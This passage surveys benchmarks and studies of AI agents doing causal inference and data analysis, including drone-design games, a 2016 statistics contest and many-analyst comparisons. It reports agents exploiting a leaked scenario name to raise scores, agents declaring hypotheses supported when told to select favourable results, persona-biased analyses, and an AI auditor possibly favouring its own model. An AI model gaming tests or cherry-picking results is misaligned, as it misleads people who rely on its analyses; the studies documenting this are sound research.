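The scaffold also has a large effect on scores. Astra, the model that was best at repairs, scored 77% on the harder set with a single-prompt scaffold, but 41% with one that split planning, coding and interpretation into separate stages. Agents had only four turns per question, so each wasted turn used up a quarter of them.

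### Designing drones from the survivors

*CausalGame*, by a separate team (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has agents design drones for a dangerous mission. The agent divides armour among components such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches to see what works, then submits a final design, which the program tests on 1,000 drones. The agent wins if a set share of them, usually 75%, survive. The 14 scenarios variously include selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders.

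In the Antenna Trap, a working antenna emits a signal that enemies can detect. The agent starts with records of earlier flights, but only for drones that came back, many of them with damaged antennas. The drones survived because a storm had destroyed their antennas, so the best choice is to leave the antenna unprotected, even though adding armour seems sensible given the damage.

The game's equations show how much harm the mistake does. An antenna can take 50 points of damage before it stops working. Each unit of armour absorbs 3.5 points, up to 80% of the total damage. Suppose a storm does 60 points of damage. With no armour, the antenna fails, and the chance of detection falls to 30% of its base rate. With the default 10 units, the armour absorbs 35 points, so the antenna takes 25 points of damage and has 25 left. That *raises* the chance of detection by 0.75 × 25/50, or 37.5 percentage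 points.

The second family of scenarios has a hidden confounder. Drones are lost because of electromagnetic interference, which happens to be stronger in low-altitude zones. Drones that fly low are therefore lost more often, which makes altitude look like the cause and suggests upgrading the engine so they can fly higher. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) compares this to the mistake of William Farr, who noticed that cholera killed fewer Londoners on higher ground and credited the altitude rather than the cleaner water.

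Two sessions from the Antenna Trap family show good and bad experimenting. Both models first tried more armour on the antenna and got evidence against that idea, but only GPT-OSS-120B considered that more armour might reduce survival. It increased the antenna's armour to 20, and only 6 of 10 drones survived. It then considered whether the antenna was attracting attacks, reduced the armour to zero, and saw 17 of 20 survive. Its final design achieved 82.5%. When MiMo-V2-Flash added armour, 9 of 20 drones survived. It concluded that other parts needed more armour too, saw 12 of 30 survive, and never tested an unprotected antenna. Its final design achieved 53.2%.

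### How far short did the agents fall?

Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times on each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with the 78–85% that the researchers calculated as optimal. The tested models are older than the leaders on ACED, and the scaffold limited some of them. A more capable coding scaffold raised the average of five models from 60.5% to 67.4%.

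Much of the shortfall comes from two scenarios in which conditions change between exploration and the final test. Models averaged 25% and 33% on these. In one, storms occur 70% of the time during exploration but 30% in the final test, which reverses the best design. An agent could learn from its experiments how storms affect each design, but not how common storms will be in the final test. Without these two scenarios, Opus 4.5's average would be 74.4%, just below the usual winning threshold.

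The stated optima are not strict ceilings either, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one version of the Antenna Trap. The gap between 68.0% and 78–85% is therefore only a rough measure of how much causal understanding the agents lacked.

### Winning without finding the mechanism

The survival rate can also overstate an agent's understanding. The researchers tried a rule that gives every component 50 units of armour, and it won four scenarios in the interference family with about 78% survival. One of the components in these scenarios is a shield, and each unit of shielding blocks 1.5% of the interference. The rule makes no adjustment for interference, but it probably won because its 50 units of shielding block 75% of it. Another rule, which submits the initial design unchanged, won a version of the Antenna Trap in which that design was already close to the best.

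Three language models graded the agents' explanations to detect this kind of success. They checked whether an agent had identified the mechanism, recognised the trap, and given a detailed, testable explanation. On each criterion, 5–7% of sessions earned full credit and 87–92% earned none. Even among the most successful designs in the Antenna Trap, the average score for identifying the mechanism was 0.42 out of 1.

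These grades are less dependable than ACED's, which a program calculates from the true model. The graders agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. In one published example, a grader gave no credit because it had not received a description of the true mechanism to compare the explanation with. If this happened often, the 5–7% figure is too low. But the agents' behaviour supports the general finding. In about 10% of Antenna Trap sessions, an agent tried a lightly armoured antenna and then submitted a heavily armoured one, which an agent that understood the danger would be unlikely to do.

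Understanding the mechanism also seems to help agents choose designs that keep performing well. Among designs that achieved 75–85% survival in exploration, survival rose by 3 points in the final test for those from sessions with full causal credit and fell by 4.5 points for the others. We would expect this if many agents chose designs that had been lucky in a small batch. Few sessions earned full causal credit, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

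The game's software revealed each scenario's internal name, which some agents used as a shortcut. One agent inferred from the words "env_shift" that the environment would change. In trials where agents noticed the name, knowing it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

### Good predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from understanding more directly. Agents work in an imaginary laboratory with crystals whose properties follow a randomly generated causal model. An agent gets earlier measurements, can experiment on one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same rules. It must also recover the causal graph and the equations.

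Given only observational data on six variables, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the prediction tasks, but its F1 score for the graph's arrows was only 0.471 out of 1. One explanation is that stable associations are often enough for prediction, while the graph also has to show what an intervention would do.

A low graph score in this setting may be partly due to the data, since observational data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. Yang and colleagues found that combining observation with experiments gave more accurate graphs. Even strong agents struggled with experiments alone, often stopping too early. Having them check their hypothesis against the evidence reduced this problem.

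### What observation alone cannot settle

Several theoretical papers from 2026 explain why experiments are sometimes necessary. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) includes the simplest case, a correlation between two variables, A and B. As with the three-variable graphs in Corr2Cause, observation alone can't determine the direction of causation, but two experiments can, one changing A and the other changing B. If changing one variable changes the other, the first causes the second. If neither change affects the other variable, a third variable probably causes both.

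*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It constructs a family of systems with m possible causes and m possible effects, where any cause may or may not influence any effect, so there are 2^(m²) possible graphs. Observational data from these systems carry no information about which graph is correct. With m = 3 there are 512 graphs, and no method can do better than a 1-in-512 guess, however much observational data it has. But three experiments, one on each possible cause, are enough to identify the graph.

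This limit applies to statisticians as much as to language models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) includes a similar theorem, which holds for every method that learns from observations and for any sample size.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) makes an argument specific to language models. It concerns "near-miss" graphs, which produce similar but not necessarily identical data. Its central theorem covers three ways of teaching a model: training it on correct answers, training it on preferences between answers, and putting examples in its prompt. Under the theorem's assumptions, all three produce a predictor that judges new cases by a fixed measure of their similarity to earlier examples. Roughly, two near-miss graphs are almost the same by this measure, so the predictor tends to give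 the same answer for both.

The theorem's main assumption is the "lazy regime", in which training changes a model so little that its internal representation of the data stays almost fixed. Real training may change those representations substantially. The theorem also doesn't obviously apply to an agent that writes and runs a statistical test, because the test can detect a small difference between two graphs if there is enough data. Two graphs are indistinguishable to every observational method only if they produce identical data.

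Background knowledge further limits where the theory applies. A model trained on reports of randomised trials already has some second-hand evidence from interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* also notes that its result doesn't directly apply to benchmarks such as CLadder, which supply the causal graph or a story about it.

The proposed system asks a language model whether one variable would change if somebody set another to a given value, then uses the answers to update the probabilities of different graphs. This involves no actual experiments, so the escape in the paper's title is less direct than it sounds. If the model's answers are wrong, the system can assign a high probability to the wrong graph.

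The result about three experiments assumes that each one reveals the exact distribution of outcomes, but an agent in ACED-Repair sees only 400 units and has to allow for chance variation.

The theory explains why an agent may need to experiment, but not most of the failures in ACED-Repair. All 12 models could intervene on any control, yet on average they tested a true lever on its own in only 55% of worlds.

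## An agent entered in a statisticians' competition: the 2016 causal inference challenge

Of the benchmarks described so far, only QRData included human scores, which came from three graduate students. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with specialists without having to recruit any. They entered ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model built for programming, in a data-analysis competition that statisticians had held ten years earlier.

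### How the contest worked

The competition was part of the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. Dorie, Hill and colleagues organised it because, as they explain in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017), statisticians who invent a method usually also design the test that compares it with its rivals, and they know their own method best. In the competition, the organisers built the datasets and other researchers supplied the methods.

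The organisers took 4,802 cases and 58 background variables from the real records of a study of pregnant women and their children. An analyst might use such variables to study how birth weight affects IQ. The organisers simulated the treatment and the outcome, so they knew the true effect in every dataset. The 77 scenarios differed in how curved the relationships were, how many cases got the treatment, and how much the effect varied between cases. Each scenario had 100 datasets, for a total of 7,700.

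In one half of the contest, entrants analysed 20 datasets by hand. In the other half, the one that Codex entered, they submitted a single script that had to analyse any dataset it received. The script had to estimate the sample average treatment effect on the treated, or SATT:

SATT = (1/n₁) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)], summed over the n₁ treated cases

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment. For the kidney-stone patients who had treatment A, this effect was 4.8 percentage points.

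The organizers told entrants in the announcement that the 58 variables included every confounder. This settled the estimand and its identification, so entrants only had to do the estimation. The contest covers much less of an analyst's job than CausalReasoningBenchmark, where an agent has to find the design itself.

### Four measures of error

Codex and the human entrants competed on the same four measures. For each dataset, let d be the estimate minus the true effect, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

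- *Bias* is the average of d. It shows whether a script tends to guess too high or too low.
- *Root mean squared error* (RMSE) is √(average of d²). It measures the typical size of the errors and gives extra weight to large ones.
- *Coverage* is the share of the 95% intervals that contain the true effect.
- *Interval length* is the average width of those intervals, also in standard deviations.

Coverage and length have to be read together, because a script can cover the truth every time by reporting enormous intervals.

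The true effect was typically about 0.68 standard deviations, and most of the human methods had an RMSE of about 0.05 or less. If the outcome were IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, an RMSE of 0.05 would be less than one point.

The most accurate of the original scripts used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART), a method that adds up many small decision trees and can therefore fit a curved relationship without the analyst specifying its shape. Dorie and colleagues found that modelling the outcome this flexibly accounted for most of the difference between good and bad methods.

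The human entrants did less well at estimating uncertainty. BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time. Another of the most accurate entries, h2o, had intervals about 6 standard deviations wide, roughly nine times the size of a typical effect.

### What Codex submitted

Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the contest instructions 20 separate times and ran each of the resulting scripts on all 7,700 datasets.

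| Scripts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Causal forests, using an existing package | RMSE in the middle of the human field, poor coverage |
| 4 | Weighting, written from scratch | Worse than most human entries |
| 5 | Weighting, written from scratch | Extreme errors |
| 3 | Weighting, written from scratch | Failed to run |

A causal forest grows many decision trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between cases, then averages their results. The eight scripts that used one produced wider intervals than most human entries, but their intervals contained the true value less often. Their estimates were probably too far off, whereas in CausalDS the agents' intervals missed mainly because they were too narrow.

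None of the 20 scripts matched the best human entries, and none used BART. This is some evidence against contamination. The prompt included the contest's name, and the results had been public since 2017, so a model that had memorized them would have been more likely to use BART.

The five worst scripts had RMSEs of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. Even the smallest of these would be an error of 46 points on the IQ scale. The script with the largest RMSE had coverage close to the ideal 95%, but only because its intervals were on average more than 65 billion standard deviations wide.

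Most benchmarks would count an estimate slightly outside the tolerance and one that is off by billions as equally wrong. Perrett and colleagues argue that this hides the errors that matter most in practice, and their results support their argument. They also recommend reporting the spread of results. The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 among the human entries and 58 billion among Codex's.

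However, that second number is a poor measure of a typical script, since it falls to 709 without the two worst. Within a script, a few large errors can also dominate the RMSE, because it squares the errors. A script that was exactly right on 7,699 datasets and wrong by 88 standard deviations on the last would have an RMSE of about 1. This may be what happened to the script with an RMSE of 112 billion, since its intervals were on average only 234,000 standard deviations wide. The median error would show how the script did on an ordinary dataset, but the study doesn't report it.

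### What went wrong in the weighting code

To estimate the effect on treated cases, an analyst must estimate how those cases would have done without the treatment. Weighting does this by making the untreated cases resemble the treated ones. The analyst first estimates each case's propensity score, e, the probability of treatment given the background variables, and then weights each untreated case by e / (1 − e).

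With the kidney stones, take A as the treatment. Among patients with large stones, 263 had A and 80 had B, so each B patient counts 263/80 = 3.29 times. Among those with small stones, 87 had A and 270 had B, so each B patient counts 0.32 times. B succeeded in 55 large-stone and 234 small-stone cases, so its weighted success rate is:

(3.29 × 55 + 0.32 × 234) / 350 = 73.2%

A succeeded in 78.0% of its cases, and the difference is the 4.8 points given above.

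Codex's scripts got this wrong in several ways. Script 1 applied the weights to the treated cases instead of the untreated ones. Script 2 averaged over all cases instead of only the treated ones, which would halve the effect to 2.4 points in the kidney-stone data. A line in Script 14 was apparently meant to add up the outcomes of treated cases, but in the programming language R it adds the number of treated cases to a total for all cases. Script 19 subtracted a list of untreated cases from a list of treated cases. When lists differ in length, as these did, R repeats the shorter list, so the script compared arbitrary pairs of people.

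Perrett and colleagues also object that nearly all the weighting scripts used linear models, although the instructions mentioned nonlinear relationships. Many of the scripts combined weights with a model of the outcome. Done properly, this method gives a sound estimate if either the weighting model or the outcome model is right, but here both were wrong.

Very large weights are the likelier explanation for the errors in the billions. Straight-line models can't explain them, because scripts 3, 6 and 17 also used such models and had no extreme errors. Those three scripts kept e between 0.01 and 0.99, so no case could count more than 99 times. Scripts 1, 2 and 19 set no limit, and when e is 0.999999, the weight is about a million.

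The three scripts that failed to run all had the same kind of bug. Each fitted a model to part of the data, then used it to make predictions about a category that didn't occur in that part.

The researchers' own annotations show how easy it is to make mistakes with this estimator. They call dividing by the share of treated cases an error in script 11, but accept the same step in script 17, where it is correct. The replacement code they print beside scripts 1 and 2 combines a list of treated cases with a list of all cases, a fault much like the one in script 19. The eight causal-forest scripts avoided these problems because they called a package that specialists had written and tested.

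### Was it a fair contest?

Codex and the humans had the same instructions, but much else differed or went unrecorded.

| | Human entrants | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than six weeks | Not reported |
| Running the code before submitting | Possible on data of their own | Not reported |
| Methods available | Those of 2016 | Those of 2016 and the following decade |
| Entries | One finished script per method | 20 scripts, all counted |
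| Crashes | The organisers restarted at least one entry many times | Three scripts counted as failures |

The second row matters most. Perrett and colleagues don't say whether Codex could run its scripts and correct them. Its mistakes suggest that it didn't run them, at least on realistic data. A programmer who saw an effect of several billion, or a warning about lists of different lengths, would look for the bug. If Codex had no chance to do this, the study compares its first drafts with people's finished work.

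The human entrants also faced constraints. The organisers announced the contest on 21 April 2016 and presented preliminary results at the conference in May. Entrants had no leaderboard, could not resubmit and, according to Perrett and colleagues, had no direct access to the datasets. They could still simulate similar data and test their scripts on it.

Selection also favoured the humans. The call went to a mailing list of about 800 people, to machine-learning lists and to a popular statistics blog, and drew 15 entries for the script contest. People who enter such a contest tend to have a method they believe in. Susan Gruber and Mark van der Laan, for example, entered targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which van der Laan had helped to invent. Stefan Wager, another entrant, went on to help develop the causal forests that Codex used. These entrants are among the best in the world at this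 task, so an agent could do worse than they did and still do as well as an ordinary statistician with a PhD.

The comparison group became stronger still after the contest. Perrett and colleagues count nine scripts as the work of human experts and set aside six others as "historical strawmen", old or naive methods that show how badly a simple approach does. The organisers had added one of the six, a linear regression, as a baseline. The other five were real entries, four of them standard commands in the statistics program Stata and one an ordinary regression. The organisers note that some entrants submitted a method because it was typical of their field, not necessarily because they thought it was the best, which is a reason to leave these out. But the six were also the least accurate of the original 15 scripts, and many working researchers would have used something like them.

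After the results came out, the organisers produced eight more scripts and an original entrant produced one. Most were improved versions of the winners. One combined BART with targeted maximum likelihood, and its intervals covered the truth almost 95% of the time, up from 82% for BART alone, but were about 50% longer. Another did worse than the entry it was based on. These scripts show how much experts can gain from feedback, which is a reason to leave the scripts out of a comparison with a model that got none.

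Two of the study's four authors, Jennifer Hill and Marc Scott, had helped to organise the original contest, and Hill introduced BART to causal inference in 2011. They are well qualified to judge the scripts, but their ties to the contest and to BART are a reason to want someone else to replicate the study. The study covers only one model, which is now several releases older than GPT-6 Astra, the leader on ACED-Repair. The contest's datasets and scoring code are public, so running a current agent through the same test would take little work.

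Perrett and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that better prompts would have produced better scripts. They answer that writing such prompts takes statistical expertise, so the results would reflect the prompt writer's skill. This is a good answer to the suggestion of telling Codex to use BART, but it doesn't apply to letting Codex run its code on a sample dataset, which takes no statistical expertise.

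The second objection is that the eight causal-forest scripts prove that Codex can work at an expert's level. They answer that the best humans still did better, and that being reliable is part of being an expert. The point about reliability is convincing, since users can't pick out the good attempts without an answer key, as with repeated runs in CausalDS. But some bad attempts are easy to spot. Throwing out the crashes and the absurd estimates would leave 12 of the 20 scripts, eight of which used causal forests.

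The researchers tested an OpenAI model because the company has described its models as having the intelligence of a PhD-level expert in anything. The study refutes that claim on this task for Codex 5.2 when it is prompted once and its answer is accepted without checking. The study can't show how an agent would do if it could test its own work.

### What a fair expert baseline needs

A better comparison would recruit statisticians and describe their training and experience. They and the agent would get the same instructions, sample dataset, software and time limit. The statisticians would also need a reason to try hard, such as a bonus for accuracy, because they wouldn't have their reputations at stake as the 2016 entrants did.

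Every submission would then count, including those that crashed, unless both sides got the same chance to fix crashes. The researchers would report each result as well as the average. If 20 statisticians submit one script each and an agent submits 20, the statisticians' spread shows how much people differ, while the agent's shows how much a single system varies between attempts. To make the spreads comparable, some of the statisticians would have to do several similar tasks. If the task also left the design open, part of the spread would be legitimate disagreement.

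Published comparisons rarely give enough detail to check all this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for the people who took the test.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would help. They wrote it for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, in consultation with 23 experts, but its questions about human baselines also apply to statistics. Under the standard, a report should state who the people were, how the researchers recruited them and got them to perform at their best, how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who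 complain about claims that a model is "above human average" when nobody has said which humans.

By this standard, the Codex study does better than most. The organisers' paper lists the entrants and their institutions, and Perrett and colleagues print the full prompt and all 20 scripts, so readers can find the uncapped weights. But the study does not describe the conditions under which Codex worked. The same questions about time, tools and effort apply to later comparisons with physicians.

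### Giving the agent a template

People with data to analyse may not care whether a model equals an expert if a system that experts have built around it gives good answers. Netflix has released one such system, oci-agent (short for observational causal inference). According to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026), a human analyst writes a plan and supplies a template code notebook with blanks for the details. One agent, the actor, fills in the blanks and runs the analysis. A second, the critic, rates the result as unsatisfactory, satisfactory with caveats or fully satisfactory, and recommends changes.

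The plan treats the analysis as target trial emulation, which means describing the randomised experiment that would answer the question and then imitating it with existing records. The template already contains the statistical code, so the actor does not have to write a weighting formula from scratch, the step Codex got wrong.

Netflix tested the workflow on data from the Atlantic conference's competition and called it "competitive" with benchmark systems. A summary of Netflix's account, thenote.app's *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, adds that the workflow beat single attempts by a model and rivalled benchmarks that people had tuned by hand. Neither gives scores or the year of the competition, so the result can't be compared with Codex's. The comparison with single attempts is more useful, because it suggests that the template and the critic improve on the model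 alone.

Netflix also describes a case from its own business, which asked how much spending time on a new type of entertainment, such as games, makes subscribers more likely to stay for two months. Given only the plan, a Claude model ran a simple linear regression and estimated an effect four times as large as oci-agent's. The critic in oci-agent had noticed that early adopters might be unusually keen subscribers anyway, and that the analysis failed a placebo test. Such a test looks for an effect where there can't be one, for instance on how much people watched before the new entertainment existed. Finding one means some bias remains.

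The smaller figure is more believable, but nobody knows the true effect. The two figures may also measure different things. According to thenote.app, the agent dropped subscribers who had no close counterparts in the other group, so its estimate applies only to those who were left. The organisers of the 2016 contest avoided datasets that called for this step, because it changes the effect being estimated.

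Netflix has no true effect to check against, so it relies on people to inspect the plans, code and plots that the agents produce. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives a reason to doubt how independent such a check is. In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI agent, which was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options for each of four decisions. The practitioners chose the favoured option 86% of the time. So when an analyst and an agent agree on a judgement call, the analyst's approval adds little evidence that the choice was right. Both options were reasonable, though, so the result doesn't show that the practitioners would have accepted a faulty formula or an effect of several billion.

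## When experts disagree: AI agents in many-analyst studies

In many-analyst studies, the organisers give independent teams the same data and question, then compare their estimates. These studies measure how much experts' designs and results vary, which a benchmark with a single reference design, such as CausalReasoningBenchmark, can't measure.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams used an international survey about whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. Each team first reproduced an earlier study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no clear effect, and then designed its own test. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly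 positive.

Some of this spread comes from the question itself. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses. They could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net migration per year) and choose among six kinds of support, so they had different estimands. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the design, but a more precise question would probably have reduced the disagreement.

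Later papers use different subsets of these teams:

- Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, use 71 teams. Judging by the members' views on immigration law, 9 teams were anti-immigration, 31 were pro-immigration and 31 were in between.
- Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use 42 teams, which they sort by whether the team expected the hypothesis to be true.
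- Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, use 20 randomly chosen teams for most comparisons, and two groups of 24 to study the influence of researchers' views.

Borjas and Breznau found an average estimate of −0.019 for anti-immigration teams and 0.014 for pro-immigration teams. The difference grew from 0.033 to 0.085 when they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. Five design choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted difference.

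Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute this result. They argue that a coding error excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradict the hypothesis of ideological bias, and that the effect is not statistically significant when those estimates are included. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stand. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, so a few teams could easily change the result.

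### Giving agents a point of view

Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing views. One persona was a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare. The other was a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks immigration doesn't have this effect. Both got the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each persona was given to twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one as its final result. The researchers repeated this with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, which made 160 reports in all.

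On immigration, the average final estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020 in the direction of their personas, counting only reports that an AI reviewer had passed. The two groups of human teams differed by 0.028. The paper's main result, that agents reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap, is the ratio of the first difference to the second.

This percentage is hard to interpret. Miao and colleagues labelled a team anti-immigration if it strongly expected the hypothesis to be true, but a researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. The human and agent estimates may also be in different units. The agents reported the change in support for each extra percentage point of immigrants, and Miao and colleagues read the human estimates the same way, but Alizadeh and colleagues give estimates from the same human study in standard deviations.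 On Miao and colleagues' reading, one human estimate they discuss, −0.35, would mean that support falls by 35 percentage points when the immigrant share rises by one.

A more convincing test doesn't involve the human teams. The researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes. The two personas still ended up 0.008 apart, so their choices alone could create a difference.

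Because the agents logged every model they fitted, the researchers could see how the gap arose. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they picked a final result. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative association. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Either response is defensible, but an agent that questions only the results that conflict with its view will tend to end up with results that support it.

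### What expert reviewers approved

Miao and colleagues also checked the reports for serious errors. They randomly selected 40 reports, ten per question, and had three people with PhD-level statistical training judge each one. The reviewers didn't know which persona had produced a report, or that an AI had written it. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports (78%). Individual reviewers passed 69% on average.

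These reviewers read a summary of each analysis, covering its sample, variables and statistical method, but not the data or code. They were told to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend. Another AI agent had already checked the reports and corrected faulty statistical inference, so the 78% doesn't describe the agents' unaided work.

The reviewers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%, but reviewers who passed reports at random at similar rates would agree on more than 60%.

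An analysis that sounds reasonable in a summary can look worse on closer inspection. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry, then look for defensible changes to the analysis that would alter the conclusions. The agents fully reproduced 579 findings, and the researchers flagged 55 of them (9.5%) because an alternative analysis seemed to reverse or seriously weaken a conclusion.

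A coauthor with medical expertise examined ten flagged cases in depth. In two, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice. In seven, it called for only a minor qualification, and one case remains open.

One of the two less defensible alternatives concerned survival from bone cancer. The agent selected tumours by their site in the body instead of using the registry's category. This added 3,974 records, and the agent found a significant improvement in survival where the paper had found none. The expert checked the database and its manuals and concluded that the extra records changed which disease the analysis was about. Selecting tumours by site would probably have seemed reasonable to someone who read only a summary.

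Ten cases judged by a single reviewer, who was also an author of the paper, aren't enough to establish how often such flags are wrong. But the results suggest that fewer analyses in studies like Miao and colleagues' would count as "defensible" if experts examined them this closely.

### Do coding agents homogenise research?

Some researchers worry more about scientists all relying on the same few language models, and so analysing data in the same way, than about agents that can support any conclusion. To test this, Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the immigration question. A specification in the table is one complete statistical model. Similarity is the number of design choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either.

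| | Claude Code | Codex | 20 human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,058 | 359 | 342 |
| Median similarity within the group | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
| Significantly negative estimates | 19.3% | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| No significant effect | 76.8% | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 3.8% | 15.8% | 19.4% |

Claude Code tried about three times as many specifications as the human teams. Codex tried about as many as the teams did, but its specifications were much more alike than theirs. Both agents also varied less than the teams in which countries they included. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries from Brady and Finnigan's study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

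The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the distributions for each of the six kinds of support and for a composite scale. The composite was the only measure on which both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. The agents seem to have built it from a more uniform set of survey questions, while people chose questions to suit their theories. But with only 20 teams, finding no significant difference doesn't prove much, and the table shows that Claude Code rarely found the positive effects that human teams found fairly often.

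The agents also tried to recover 72 published coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's study. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 69% of them and Codex for 78%, but the exact figures almost never matched. Given the original code, both agents reproduced the exact figures. Much of the difference came from details missing from the article, such as how to handle the value 999,996, which means "no answer" in the income data. The published table also has a misprint that marks one coefficient as more significant than it is, so an agent that calculated its significance correctly would be marked wrong.

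### Beliefs, instructions and models

Prompting an agent to take a view had no clear effect in this study. With an anti-immigration prompt, each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007. Differences in study design may explain why Miao and colleagues found a different result. Their prompt reminded agents of their perspective in every round, and they compared agents with opposite views using the one result that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one view with a neutral prompt and averaged all the models that an agent ran, which would hide any bias in the choice of a final result.

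A direct instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis had a much larger effect on the agents' conclusions, but not on their estimates. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18. For Codex, the number rose from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's plans did not specify what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs declared the hypothesis supported.

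Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, likewise found that instructions mattered more than beliefs. They ran four models with five personas on three datasets. One came from an earlier study in which 20 of 29 human teams found that football referees gave significantly more red cards to dark-skinned players. The other two were about the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed and the link between television news and political views.

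Bertran and colleagues told every agent which estimand to use, so Engzell's objection doesn't explain the disagreement here. The estimates still varied widely, and on television news they even differed in sign. Depending on the dataset, agents whose prompt encouraged them to hunt for significant results supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made much less difference.

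Agents with the same persona often reached different conclusions about the referees and the programmers when they ran on different models. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents analyse stock-market data and found that different models strongly favoured particular methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one standard measure, while all those running on Claude Opus used another.

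An AI auditor rejected a third of Bertran and colleagues' 4,946 runs, including 57% of those with the most aggressive prompt. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the differences between personas but did not remove them. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it was auditing, and it rejected that model's runs least often. Sonnet may have done better work, but this would be easier to believe if the auditor had run on a different model.

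Letting agents read each other's work did not produce a trustworthy consensus either. In Gao and Xiao's study, written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply narrowed the spread among those that settled on the same measure, but mostly because agents copied the reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

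### What to compare an agent with

If a benchmark took its reference answer from one of the 73 immigration teams, an agent's score would depend heavily on which team was chosen. Accepting any answer within the range of the teams' answers would be fairer but far too easy. That range includes both strongly negative and strongly positive effects, so an agent could pass by answering zero without opening the data file.

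Comparing distributions is a stricter test of the agent. Researchers would run it many times and check whether its estimates have the same centre and spread as those of human teams, and whether the same design choices shift them. However, matching the human distribution wouldn't make the agent's estimates correct. In the immigration study, more than half of the researchers were sociologists, and all the teams had started by reproducing the same null result. The distribution includes the teams' mistakes, so an agent that made fewer could match it less well. Similar estimates can also come with very different conclusions, as they did when Claude Code was told to support the hypothesis.

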